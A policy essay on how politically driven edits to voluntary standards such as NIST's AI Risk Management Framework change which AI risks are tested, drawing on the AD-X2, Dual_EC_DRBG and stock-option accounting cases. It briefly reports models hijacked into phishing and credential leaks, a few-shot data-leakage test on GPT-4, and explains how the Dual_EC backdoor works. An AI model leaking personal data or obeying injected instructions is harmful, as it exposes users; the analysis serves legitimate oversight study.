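# How Political Revision of Technical Standards Changes Which AI Risks Get Measured

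## How the text of a voluntary framework becomes a test

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way to make, measure or manage something. AI developers, auditors and government testing laboratories rely on such documents because they need a list of specific harms before they can test a model for them. Many of these lists appear in voluntary frameworks, which are published guidance that no law requires anyone to follow, though those who do may benefit under laws or contracts, or with customers.

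Governments have sometimes rewritten these lists. A political revision is a change to a technical document that elected officials or their appointees order or urge for reasons other than new technical evidence. Whether it changes what anyone measures depends on a fairly long series of steps between the document and the test, each taken by different people with different incentives.

The terms "standard", "framework" and "risk taxonomy" overlap in everyday use. A standard in the strict sense contains requirements that an outsider can check. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The security consultancy RockCyber says it is the one auditors will ask about when a company wants a certificate. A framework is looser and sets out aims, with suggestions for reaching them. A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm a technology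 may cause, which people use to decide what to test. It may stand alone or form part of a framework.

Government agencies write some of these documents, and committees of national delegates write others through consensus bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies and university researchers also write their own. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 AI risk taxonomies. One from MIT lists over 1,700 risks, while another lists 314 risk types drawn from regulations and company policies. IBM sorts risks by the stage of a system's life at which they arise, and a Chinese standards committee sorts them by source. The taxonomy an auditor chooses determines much of what the audit can find.

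### The AI RMF and its Generative AI Profile

The best-known American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write an AI risk framework, according to the agency's *Executive Summary* (2023). Drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. OODA Loop's *NIST Makes Available the Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) reports about 400 sets of formal comments. NIST published the framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, in January 2023.

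The framework divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's habits. In Map, a company works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it might hurt. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers what the company does about the results. The four functions contain 72 numbered subcategories, 22 of them in Measure. Each subcategory describes a finished outcome in a sentence or two, such as a risk that "is examined and documented" or a process that is in place.

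The framework also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. MEASURE 2.5 to MEASURE 2.11 cover these roughly one at a time. MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, matches none of the seven.

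In July 2024 the agency added a companion for systems that generate text, images and other content. Its title is that of the parent document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and people know it by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile. It defines twelve risks:

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to the means of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
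- confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy: leaks or unauthorised use of personal and sensitive data
- environmental impacts of the computing that models consume
- harmful bias or homogenization: amplified bias, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike
- human-AI configuration: people relying too heavily on a system, or becoming emotionally entangled with it
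- information integrity: content that blurs fact and fiction, up to large disinformation campaigns
- information security: cheaper hacking, and new ways to attack the AI system itself
- intellectual property: copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic child sexual abuse material
- value chain and component integration: data or parts from suppliers that nobody can trace

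From the start, NIST openly limited its list to risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out what it called speculative risks of more advanced future systems.

### One line, followed to its result

The full text of MEASURE 2.7 is that an AI system's security and resilience, "as identified in the MAP function", "are evaluated and documented". NIST lists data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), adversarial examples (inputs that attackers build to fool it) and theft of the model or its training data among common security concerns. Resilience is the ability to return to normal after something unexpected goes wrong. Because of the wording about the MAP function, a company that recorded no security risk at the Map stage has nothing to evaluate and can still claim to have followed the item.

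Reputation is the main incentive at this first step. OODA Loop reported that when NIST released the framework, it also published statements from organisations that had already committed to use or promote it. NIST acknowledged that use of the AI RMF alone will not provide the appropriate incentives.

Suggested actions come next. NIST publishes them in an online companion called the Playbook and says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" as suit them. The Generative AI Profile has nine more for MEASURE 2.7. In the seventh, which is the closest to a test, NIST proposes red-teaming (people playing the attacker) against prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into what a model reads), data poisoning, model extraction and several other attacks. NIST does not specify a test set, a number of attempts or an attack success rate that would count as failure.

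Three of the other eight actions deal mainly with content provenance, the tracing of where a text or image came from, and one of them is a survey asking users how authentic the content seems. Content provenance is an odd fit under security, and it is probably there because the public working group behind the Profile confined itself to four topics, of which it was one. A company could run the survey and file it under 2.7 without ever attacking its own model. In its comments on the second draft of the AI RMF, Adversa AI, a firm with its own red team, had asked NIST to extend MEASURE 2.7 and offered a list of vulnerabilities from its analysis of 5,000 academic works. It also argued that adversarial testing needs a baseline for coverage and quality, but the final item contains none.

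Someone inside the company then has to turn the suggestions into policy that staff must follow, and the law can give companies more reason to do this. A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named framework. A cautious legal department would see that as close to an obligation. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* says more mildly that the materials are voluntary but hint at what regulators may want to see.

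A law that rewards compliance with an outside document has to adopt that document, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The legislature can name a fixed version, so that the legal test doesn't change when the agency revises the document, but the test then becomes outdated. If the law instead names the latest version, anyone who can revise the document can change the legal test without a vote by legislators. When an official removes an item from the framework, companies no longer have to meet that item to qualify for the law's protection.

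Procurement can also turn a voluntary framework into a required test. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) urged the US administration to require independent red-teaming of high-risk AI systems before federal agencies buy them, and to have NIST and other agencies write standards that bind contractors. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, reasoned that government purchasing already shapes private industry's standards.

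The policy stage is weak because it depends on interpretation. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of the AI RMF for developers of the largest models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Their additions to MEASURE 2.7 cover protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the possibility that a backdoor can't be removed. They place red-teaming under MEASURE 1.1. Two careful readings of the same line therefore lead a security team to do different work. Policies can also demand more than the text does. *AI Red Teaming Techniques* (Leung, 2026), an article for risk managers, says that NIST's Profile "requires" red-team exercises before deployment and that they are "not optional". NIST calls such exercises suggested actions, but a compliance officer who believed the article would probably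 budget for a red team.

Choosing a test comes after the policy and may be the weakest step. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, point out in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* that it is hard even to define what a test of whether a model is "safe" should measure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses narrowly on technical flaws in models and neglects the people and organisations around them. Tests also go out of date. NIST found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones, with some tricked into sending phishing emails or giving up users' login credentials, and it added that security evaluations have to keep changing because attackers do. A company can evaluate and document its security by running an old set of attacks and recording that it passed, but it will learn little about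 how well it can resist newer ones.

Few outsiders see which tests a company considered and dropped, so there is little outside pressure on its choices. Makers of testing tools have some influence over which tests are run. Promptfoo's *NIST AI RMF* offers users a scan for "NIST AI RMF compliance". For a customer who runs it, Promptfoo's selection of attacks determines what MEASURE 2.7 means in practice.

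Any results that become public appear in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release. Developers are again under pressure to protect their reputations here, and customers who compare cards add to that pressure. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing much of the documentation this way, but they accept that developers can responsibly leave out details that would help attackers, such as security vulnerabilities. This exception is sensible, but a reader of the card may be unable to tell whether the developer withheld its findings on vulnerabilities or never tested for them.

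Commercial pressure is probably strongest at the last stage, the auditor's checklist, because a buyer can refuse to sign. TrustAtlas, a site that scores AI vendors, turns the Measure function into questions for buyers to ask about security testing, red-teaming, third-party audits and past incidents. An insurer could ask the same questions before setting a premium. For auditors, the Secure Controls Framework matches each NIST item to controls in its own catalogue and scores the strength of each match. But a control often describes an organizational arrangement rather than a measurement. In MTSI's *AAIRAF Assessor Checklist v5.3* (2025), one item is whether there is clear leadership and governance for AI security. The assessor marks Y, N, P or NA, and can honestly mark Y without anyone having attacked a model.

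Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Eticas and have a method to promote, give one full example of turning NIST's text into a test. To measure leakage of personal data, the test places email addresses in the material a model is working from and counts how often the model discloses them. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4-0314 disclosed them in 0% of trials. After one demonstration of a model leaking data the rate was 51%, and after three it was 84%. Eticas converts each rate to a severity from 0 to 5, here 1, 4 and 5, and bases the grade on the worst, which gave an E, the lowest grade. The figures come from a public benchmark and an early version of GPT-4, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about current models. Eticas had to supply the probes, the metric, the severity bands and the rule for combining them, because NIST's text included none of these.

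### Whether the wording matters

That example supports the objection that editing a voluntary framework does little to change what developers test. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry in a reference on software quality, describes the framework as a process for managing risk with no fixed set of controls. NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgment, says the framework's actions are not a checklist, and lets organisations choose among its subcategories. In federal information security, according to MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, agencies generally follow a different NIST framework, which calls for controls from a published catalogue. Deleting a control from that catalogue removes something engineers would otherwise install, whereas deleting a word from the AI RMF only removes a topic from discussion. Developers that test for bias for their own reasons will continue to do so, and the rest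 were never obliged to start.

The objection seems mostly right for developers with their own test programmes, but it is too strong as a general claim, partly because the Generative AI Profile is more specific than the framework it supplements. Under MEASURE 2.11, on fairness, NIST names benchmarks such as Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. It also names statistical measures such as demographic parity, which compares how often different groups receive a given outcome. Deleting that passage would remove a pointer to a test that a small company could run with little preparation.

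MEASURE 1.1 calls on organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. A company that skips a risk on the framework's list is therefore expected, at least on paper, to explain why. Once that risk is removed from the list, the company can skip it without explanation.

Checklists, scanning tools and vendor questionnaires reuse NIST's categories and numbering, which spreads its wording further. This copying also limits the damage that one edit can do. Eticas matched its data-leakage risk to seven outside frameworks, so if one of them deleted the risk, six would still list it. A change to NIST's text should therefore have the most effect on risks that few other bodies list, and in organisations that have no tests of their own.

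### Five kinds of revision

The simplest kind of revision is removing an item. The White House ordered this in July 2025, when it told NIST to eliminate the AI RMF's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. When an item is deleted, the suggested actions that depend on it lose their basis, as do the matching rows in auditors' tables.

Adding an item to a framework creates demand for a test that may not exist yet. The Eticas taxonomy lists data leakage between customers as a form of privacy risk, but the firm has no test for it yet and shows an empty slot. An addition that follows a politician's order is not necessarily political in the sense used here. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for the Generative AI Profile, but NIST chose the twelve risks after consulting the public and based its choice on evidence.

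Redefining a term is harder to spot because the label stays the same while what counts under it changes. Ordinary drafting can also alter scope. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* lists "dangerous or violent recommendations" among the risks in the April 2024 draft of the Profile. The final version renamed that category and included hateful content in it, keeping the old name in a footnote. A new name doesn't necessarily change the scope, however. Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stayed the same when a White House order of September 2026 told agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

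The AI RMF's Measure items have no numbers or thresholds to revise, but Eticas's grading scheme does. It assigns the top severity, 5, once a model discloses personal data from its working material in 60% of trials. For data the model memorised in training, the threshold is 30%, because the person affected doesn't know about the exposure. A leak rate of 51% is therefore severity 4 on the first scale and would be severity 5 on the second. Revising a threshold can change the finding even if the model stays the same.

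The fifth kind changes who does the testing or what they publish, without changing the text. A government can shift work from outside testers (third-party evaluation) to the developers themselves (first-party evaluation), or set up its own programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST set up such a programme in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. NIST did not need to change the wording of the AI RMF to do this.

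## Pressure on the US standards agency: the battery additive of 1953 and the random number generator of 2006

NIST came under outside pressure over its technical work long before it wrote the AI RMF. In 1953, when it was still called the National Bureau of Standards, the Secretary of Commerce forced its director to resign after a public dispute over the bureau's test result for a battery additive. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers that included a method from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect American ones. The method very probably had a back door. The NSA's influence was hidden and, unlike the pressure over the battery additive, affected the text of a standard.

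### What the Bureau measured

The additive was a powder called AD-X2, made by Pioneers, a small company in Oakland, California. Its president, Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer, claimed in his brochure that the powder would return about 70% of discarded "sulfated" batteries to service.

A lead-acid battery produces current by turning the soft paste on its plates into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the reaction. If a discharged battery stands for a long time, the fine sulfate crystals grow into a hard mass that makes the battery difficult to charge. Slow charging, alternated with discharging, can often revive it without any additive. Ritchie's instructions told customers to charge slowly in this way, so a customer could revive a battery by following them and credit the powder.

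Only a comparison with untreated batteries could separate the two effects. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's history, the Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. Its chemists found that AD-X2 was almost entirely magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate (Epsom and Glauber's salts). In one series of tests on five badly sulfated batteries, staff treated one with AD-X2 and the others with similar mixtures, leaving one cell of each battery untreated. They saw no benefit, and the Army had already found none in a test of 200 batteries in vehicles.

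The Bureau published these findings in January 1951 as Circular 504. The circular did not name AD-X2, because the Bureau's policy was neither to endorse nor condemn a brand. But the Bureau had already broken that policy by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a business group that campaigned against misleading advertising, name the product in a bulletin. Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 during 1951.

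Ritchie complained that the Bureau had not tested his product properly, and he asked his distributors to write to their senators. Twenty-eight senators and one congressman contacted the Bureau in the second half of the year. Allen Astin, who became director around this time, hoped to settle the matter with a procedure that Ritchie had proposed. In the summer of 1952, the Bureau treated a randomly chosen half of a set of batteries. Only Astin knew which ones, so the staff took their measurements blind. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from ten of the batteries and could not tell the treated from the untreated.

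Ritchie rejected the result. His procedure called for replacing some acid with water whenever the electrolyte became too dense, but AD-X2 itself made the liquid slightly denser, so the treated batteries might have received water that the others did not. The Bureau had raised the density limit for both groups. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to this, but nobody had put it in writing, and Ritchie called the change "ruinous".

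In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small business committee announced that tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supported AD-X2. Their press release left out a comment by James Beattie, a member of the MIT team, that he could not say the effects would benefit a battery in normal use. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of the eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only in acid so dilute that the battery would have been nearly flat.

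### The market as judge

President Eisenhower's new Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, took office in early 1953 promising a better climate for business. He had some personal reason to believe in AD-X2, since a company where he was a director had revived an expensive battery with help from Ritchie's people. On 24 February the Post Office, relying partly on the Bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail marked "Fraudulent". It suspended the order three days later, after Weeks intervened. His assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, a former pen company president, then stopped the Bureau from giving the public any information on battery additives. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation.

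A week later, Weeks told the Senate committee that he was not a man of science but that, as a practical man, he thought the Bureau had not been objective enough, "because they discount entirely the play of the market place". This was a serious argument, because companies that ran fleets of vehicles had money at stake and kept reordering, which is hard to explain if the powder did nothing. The committee's chairman, Edward Thye, made the same point to Astin in June. Astin replied that a fleet owner's experience would mean something if he had treated half his batteries, left the other half alone and used both under the same conditions. None of the satisfied customers had done this. Following the product's instructions could also revive a battery without the powder, so sales were poor evidence that the powder worked.

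Weeks had a stronger case when he spoke of the Bureau's power. The Bureau had no authority to regulate anyone, but the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted on its findings, and a small company could hardly survive their actions. The AI RMF can gain force in much the same way when others act on it.

Weeks also withdrew Circular 504 and the Bureau's other publications on additives. According to NIST, a Commerce official had earlier told the Bureau to burn every copy of the circular, but they agreed to impound the copies instead. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data to preserve it. In April the department began requiring advance approval for many of the Bureau's new publications, including some unrelated to batteries.

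Staff and scientists reacted immediately. According to History Today's *AD-X2*, employees arriving for work on 3 April found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. The American Physical Society warned that the affair would make it harder to recruit scientists into government. As many as 400 staff threatened to leave. The Bureau also developed weapons for the military, and the official in charge of that work wrote that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile programme.

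Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the Bureau's work on AD-X2. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused to organise a review unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, and he later became a strong supporter of the Bureau.

### What happened to the tests

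The Academy's panel reported on 30 October 1953 that the Bureau's battery testing was excellent and that the data were adequate to support the conclusion that AD-X2 was "without merit". It also recommended that the Bureau stop testing the product, but one small comparison continued. At the panel's request, staff had treated three of six lead-acid cells in the Bureau's own power supply with AD-X2 and returned all six to ordinary use. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had on average 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells are too few to show that the powder did harm, but the result gives no sign that it helped.

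The Bureau's findings stayed out of circulation even after its science was vindicated. As far as the Bureau's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on Circular 504. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), a much fuller account of the tests, was marked "administratively restricted", and a stamp on its title page shows that it was approved for public release in October 2015.

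The regulators did not follow the Academy either. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953, before the panel reported. An FTC examiner later decided that users' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dismissed its complaint in 1956. Ritchie lost only when he began advertising that the government had tested and approved his product. The FTC ordered him to stop making that claim in 1960.

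The Bureau's remit changed too. A separate committee under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that the Secretary of Commerce share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests, so that the Bureau could keep to the science. The Bureau eventually stopped such testing altogether. Its tests for regulators had cost about $25,000 in 1952, only 0.05% of its budget. Kelly's committee also recommended doing more basic research and moving weapons work out of the Bureau, and 2,000 staff moved to the armed forces. NIST acknowledges that these changes might have happened without AD-X2. Political pressure did not reverse the Bureau's finding, but it probably hastened the end of the kind of testing that had produced it.

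### Constants that could hide a key

The random number generator involved a different kind of influence. Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess. A computer usually makes them with an algorithm that stretches a short, unpredictable starting value into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is. In 2006, NIST offered four such algorithms in Special Publication 800-90. One, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), came from the NSA.

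Dual_EC uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding that many copies of it together, using a standard rule for adding points on the curve. A computer can do this easily, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It calculates sQ and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

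Suppose that the person who supplied the constants had first chosen Q and a private number e, and then set P = eQ. From one block of output, that person can try every possibility for the missing digits (16 bits, or 65,536 combinations, on the smallest curve in the standard) and so recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by e gives

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,

which contains the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which guess was right, and every later number follows. The cr.yp.to blog (2014) describes the back door as a secret number of 78 digits. Nobody else can calculate e from P and Q, or tell by looking at them whether anyone knows it. If the supplier had demonstrably chosen the points at random, users could have been confident that nobody did.

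Dual_EC also had a more visible fault, a slight bias in its output. Researchers showed in 2006 that the output failed statistical tests for randomness. Discarding more digits at each step would have corrected the bias and also left the holder of e with far too many combinations to try. The NSA said the correction was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

### The warnings and the leak

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes reports by individual experts who reconstructed the generator's history. In October 2004, NIST staff asked where the generator's constants came from and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005, members of the industry committee drafting a parallel standard knew that a back door was possible. A patent application with a January 2005 priority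 date described an "escrow key" and a way of choosing the constants to avoid one.

NIST responded by adding a method for generating other constants, but recommended the original ones and did not explain why anyone might want to replace them. It had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, knew that the Defense Department already used the algorithm, and thought a back door unlikely.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the problem at Crypto, a leading cryptography conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired* that November. NIST replied that it had no plans to withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. This was a weak answer, because a well-hidden back door would leave no such evidence. Many cryptographers had already decided not to trust Dual_EC, but it remained in the standard for another six years.

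In September 2013, news organisations reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and in April 2014 it removed the algorithm from its draft guidance. Customers still had to find the flaw in products already in use. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reports that NIST advised federal agencies and other buyers to ask vendors whether their products relied on the algorithm and, if so, to have them reconfigured.

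### How certification spread the constants

Those products often carried a certificate from a programme NIST has run since 1995, in which laboratories check encryption products against its standards. To get Dual_EC validated, a vendor had to include the original P and Q. A cautious vendor could have added its own constants, but NIST told the reviewers that it knew of no one who had asked to validate any.

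A laboratory in this programme checked whether a product followed the published text, and had no reason to ask who had chosen the constants. A careful laboratory would therefore have confirmed that the product contained the suspect constants. An auditor who works from a checklist copied from the AI RMF is in a similar position, because the checklist repeats any flaws in the framework.

NIST counted over 50 validated modules that contained Dual_EC, while the cr.yp.to blog reports 73 certificates for implementations between July 2008 and March 2014. If those dates mark the first and last certificates, NIST was still issuing them six months after its warning. These figures are a poor measure of actual use, because a product could include all four algorithms but run one other than Dual_EC. Some versions of BSAFE, a widely sold software library from the company RSA, used Dual_EC by default.

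### The 2014 review

NIST itself requested the outside review, and seven experts took part. Federal rules on advisory committees barred a joint report, so they wrote separate ones, and they did not fully agree. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a back door, and believed NIST had acted in good faith but deferred far too much to the NSA. Steven Lipner of Microsoft found no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm, but he saw no justification for keeping the origin of the constants secret. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, called NIST negligent and said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit.

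Some of that uncertainty came from how the review worked. The NSA sent nobody to the main meeting, and NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA cleared it. Preneel wrote his report without seeing the internal documents. The reviewers still praised NIST's staff for their frankness. One staff member admitted that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

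NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. A law required NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee urged NIST's managers to seek changes wherever this requirement hindered NIST's independent work. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response.

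NIST would have lost useful expertise if it had cut the NSA out entirely. In the 1970s, the NSA's changes to the Data Encryption Standard, the government's first public cipher, protected the cipher against an attack that academic researchers had not yet discovered. But according to Felten, the NSA also argued for shortening the key from 64 bits to 56, which divided the number of possible keys by 256. NIST has no written record of why its predecessor agreed. Felten knew of no technical reason for the shorter key, though Lipner thought it had at least made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the day.

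### Open pressure and covert influence

The NSA is a security agency, and nothing in the review suggests that elected officials ordered the inclusion of Dual_EC, so this was not a political revision in the sense used here. The case still shows how much longer a correction can take when nobody admits to having influenced the text.

About 300 newspapers reported Astin's dismissal a week after Sheaffer asked for his resignation. His reprieve came after 24 days, his reinstatement after five months and the Academy's verdict after seven. Specialists noticed the danger in Dual_EC before NIST published the standard, but NIST didn't remove the algorithm until about eight years after publication.

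Leverage explains part of the difference. Weeks needed the Academy to cooperate and the Bureau's weapons scientists to stay. The cryptographers had a sound argument, but they could prove only that a back door was possible, and NIST could ignore them with little consequence until the leak. The evidence was also easier to check in the battery case, because any competent laboratory could repeat the tests, while nobody outside the NSA could check how it had chosen P and Q.

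A politically ordered deletion from the AI RMF is as visible as Astin's dismissal, so outsiders should notice it quickly. It may still be harder to correct, because there is no factual claim for another laboratory to test. The Academy could decide whether AD-X2 revived batteries, but whether a framework should mention a particular risk is partly a question of priorities, so officials can defend the deletion without disputing any measurement.

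## Stock options and the accounting rule that Congress stopped

The Secretary of Commerce could demand Astin's resignation because the Bureau belonged to his department. No politician has that power over the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation of accounting experts that writes the rules for American companies' financial reports. FASB is still exposed to politics. *Stock Options*, a report for Congress by Lyke and Shorter (2005), explains that legal authority over those rules lies with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, which generally defers to FASB.

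In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense. The Senate voted 88 to 9 in May 1994 to urge FASB to keep the old rule, and FASB dropped the requirement that December. It imposed the requirement ten years later. In the meantime, companies had to calculate the cost of the options but didn't have to subtract it from their reported profits.

### A $10 million grant

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share in the company at a fixed price, usually after working there for a few more years (the vesting period). Suppose a company whose shares trade at $30 grants its staff one million options to buy at $30. The options are worth something from the first day because the share price may rise, and employees don't have to buy if it falls. If each option is worth $10, the grant is worth $10 million. The company has sales of $100 million and other costs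 of $80 million. For simplicity, this example assumes that the options vest within the year and that there is no tax.

| | Options not counted | Options counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 million | $100 million |
| Other costs | $80 million | $80 million |
| Option expense | $0 | $10 million |
| Profit | $20 million | $10 million |

Under the rule in force since 1972, the expense was the option's intrinsic value, which was the share's market price on the grant date minus the price the employee would have to pay. Here that is $30 minus $30, or zero. Companies usually set the two prices equal, so most reported no expense. FASB wanted them to use fair value, an estimate of what the option would sell for between willing parties. The estimate depends on the two prices, the option's expected life, how much the share price varies, dividends and interest rates. Companies would spread the expense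 over the vesting period. If these options had vested over four years, the charge would have been $2.5 million a year and the first year's profit would have been $17.5 million.

In accounting, a company recognises a cost when it includes that cost in its totals, and discloses a cost when it only reports it elsewhere, such as in a note. If the company above only discloses the cost of its options, its income statement shows a profit of $20 million and a footnote gives the $10 million figure. FASB held that disclosure is no substitute for recognition, even though a careful reader can find both figures. The same distinction would also apply to an AI test result published in an appendix but left out of the overall risk rating.

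FASB's *Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (1995) illustrates the problem using three companies that each report $6 million of staff costs. One grants no options. At the others, options make up 20% and 40% of total pay, so their true costs are $7.5 million and $10 million, but all three look the same to anyone comparing reported costs. *Accounting for Employee Stock Options* (Ruud 2004), a Congressional Budget Office paper, cites a quarter in which Cisco reported earnings of $618 million. Counting its options as a cost would have cut that to $250 million.

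### The campaign

FASB had been working on the question since 1984, and its members voted unanimously that options were a cost whenever the issue came up. More than 450 letters, most of them hostile, arrived in 1992 and the first part of 1993, before there was a formal proposal. The June 1993 draft would have required companies to disclose the cost for three years and then recognise it. FASB (1993) argued in its announcement that accounts that left out such costs were not credible. It received another 1,786 letters, about 1,000 of them form letters, and later remarked that some writers objected for reasons that "had little to do with accounting".

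High-technology companies led the opposition. Many young firms paid staff partly in options because they were short of cash, and they feared that lower reported profits would make it harder to raise money. A memo for a March 1994 rally in Silicon Valley warned employees that "7 Bureaucrats" threatened their options and the valley's security; the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* reproduces part of it. The six largest accounting firms also expressed concern in a joint letter. In Congress, the leading opponent was Joe Lieberman, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, FASB's home state. He called FASB's process a sham and asked the SEC to stop the project, according to his office's *Senator Lieberman Calls For S.E.C. Action On Stock Options* (1993).

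FASB answered the economic argument by saying that the new rule would make it harder for a company to raise money only if investors had previously believed its options cost nothing, in which case the rule would be correcting a mistake. FASB also expected companies to keep any option scheme that motivated staff enough to pay for itself. This reply was reasonable, but it did little to address the concerns of an executive whose competitors might report higher profits.

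### Whether anyone could value the options

Many opponents doubted that anyone could value employee options accurately enough to include them in the accounts. The standard formulas, such as Black-Scholes, were designed for options that the holder can sell. Employees generally can't sell theirs, have to wait before using them, and lose them if they leave before then. FASB adjusted for these restrictions by basing the value on how long employees were expected to hold the options, usually less than the maximum term, and by excluding options that never vested.

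It also pointed out that company accounts contain many estimates, including banks' loan losses and future pension costs. Some companies already used option formulas to set staff pay, though they said the results were too rough for an income statement. FASB replied that an approximately right figure was better than none, and that zero was not a reasonable estimate for a newly granted option.

The opponents had a good response about pensions. A company eventually pays its pensions in cash, so its estimates are corrected to match what it pays, whereas nobody corrects the value placed on an option when it was granted. FASB answered that the correction for pensions could take decades, while investors have to rely on each year's accounts. The only way to get the same correction for options was to wait until employees used them and record the employees' gains as an expense, which most of the people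 making this argument also firmly opposed.

FASB had the stronger argument. Even if the $10 million estimate in the example were wrong by 30%, it would be much closer to the truth than zero. But the opponents had found a weakness, because managers can skew an estimate that nobody will ever check against an outcome.

### Two Senate votes and a footnote

On 3 May 1994 the Senate passed two conflicting resolutions. It adopted an amendment on protecting accounting principles from Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, by 94 votes to 2, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*. FASB's account quotes the amendment as stating that Congress should not impair the board's objectivity "by legislating accounting rules". Lieberman's amendment, which urged FASB to leave the treatment of options alone, passed by 88 to 9, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98*, so at least 82 senators must have voted for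 both.

Neither resolution had legal force. FASB's chairman, Beresford (1994), wrote to Levin ten days later that the board was "especially heartened" by the vote for its independence. He said the board had neither the mandate nor the competence to judge the economic effects that critics predicted. He argued that leaving a cost out of the accounts "only withholds information" and did not change the transaction.

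Other members of Congress had introduced bills that would have required the SEC to reject the rule. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had supported FASB but now advised it not to risk its future over options. He later regretted this, fearing that he had encouraged Congress to meddle more. In December 1994 FASB decided to recommend fair value without requiring it. The final rule, Statement 123, appeared in October 1995 and let a company keep the old method if it showed in a footnote what its profit would have been under fair value.

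By its own account in the new standard, FASB retreated for political reasons. It wrote that the dispute had come to threaten the future of private standard-setting, and that it chose disclosure to end a divisive debate, "not because it believes that solution is the best way" to improve financial reporting. It also avoided endorsing arguments it had rejected, such as the claim that new options have no value, because opponents could have used them against later rules. NIST left no comparable explanation when it kept the suspect constants in Dual_EC.

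NCEO's *Companies Protest FASB Stock Option Proposal* (1995) reports that 400 companies petitioned against even disclosing option values in a footnote, saying that no acceptable formula existed for calculating them and that disclosure could help their competitors. Their position was consistent, because if the values were meaningless, moving them to a footnote would not make them useful.

### What companies did with the choice

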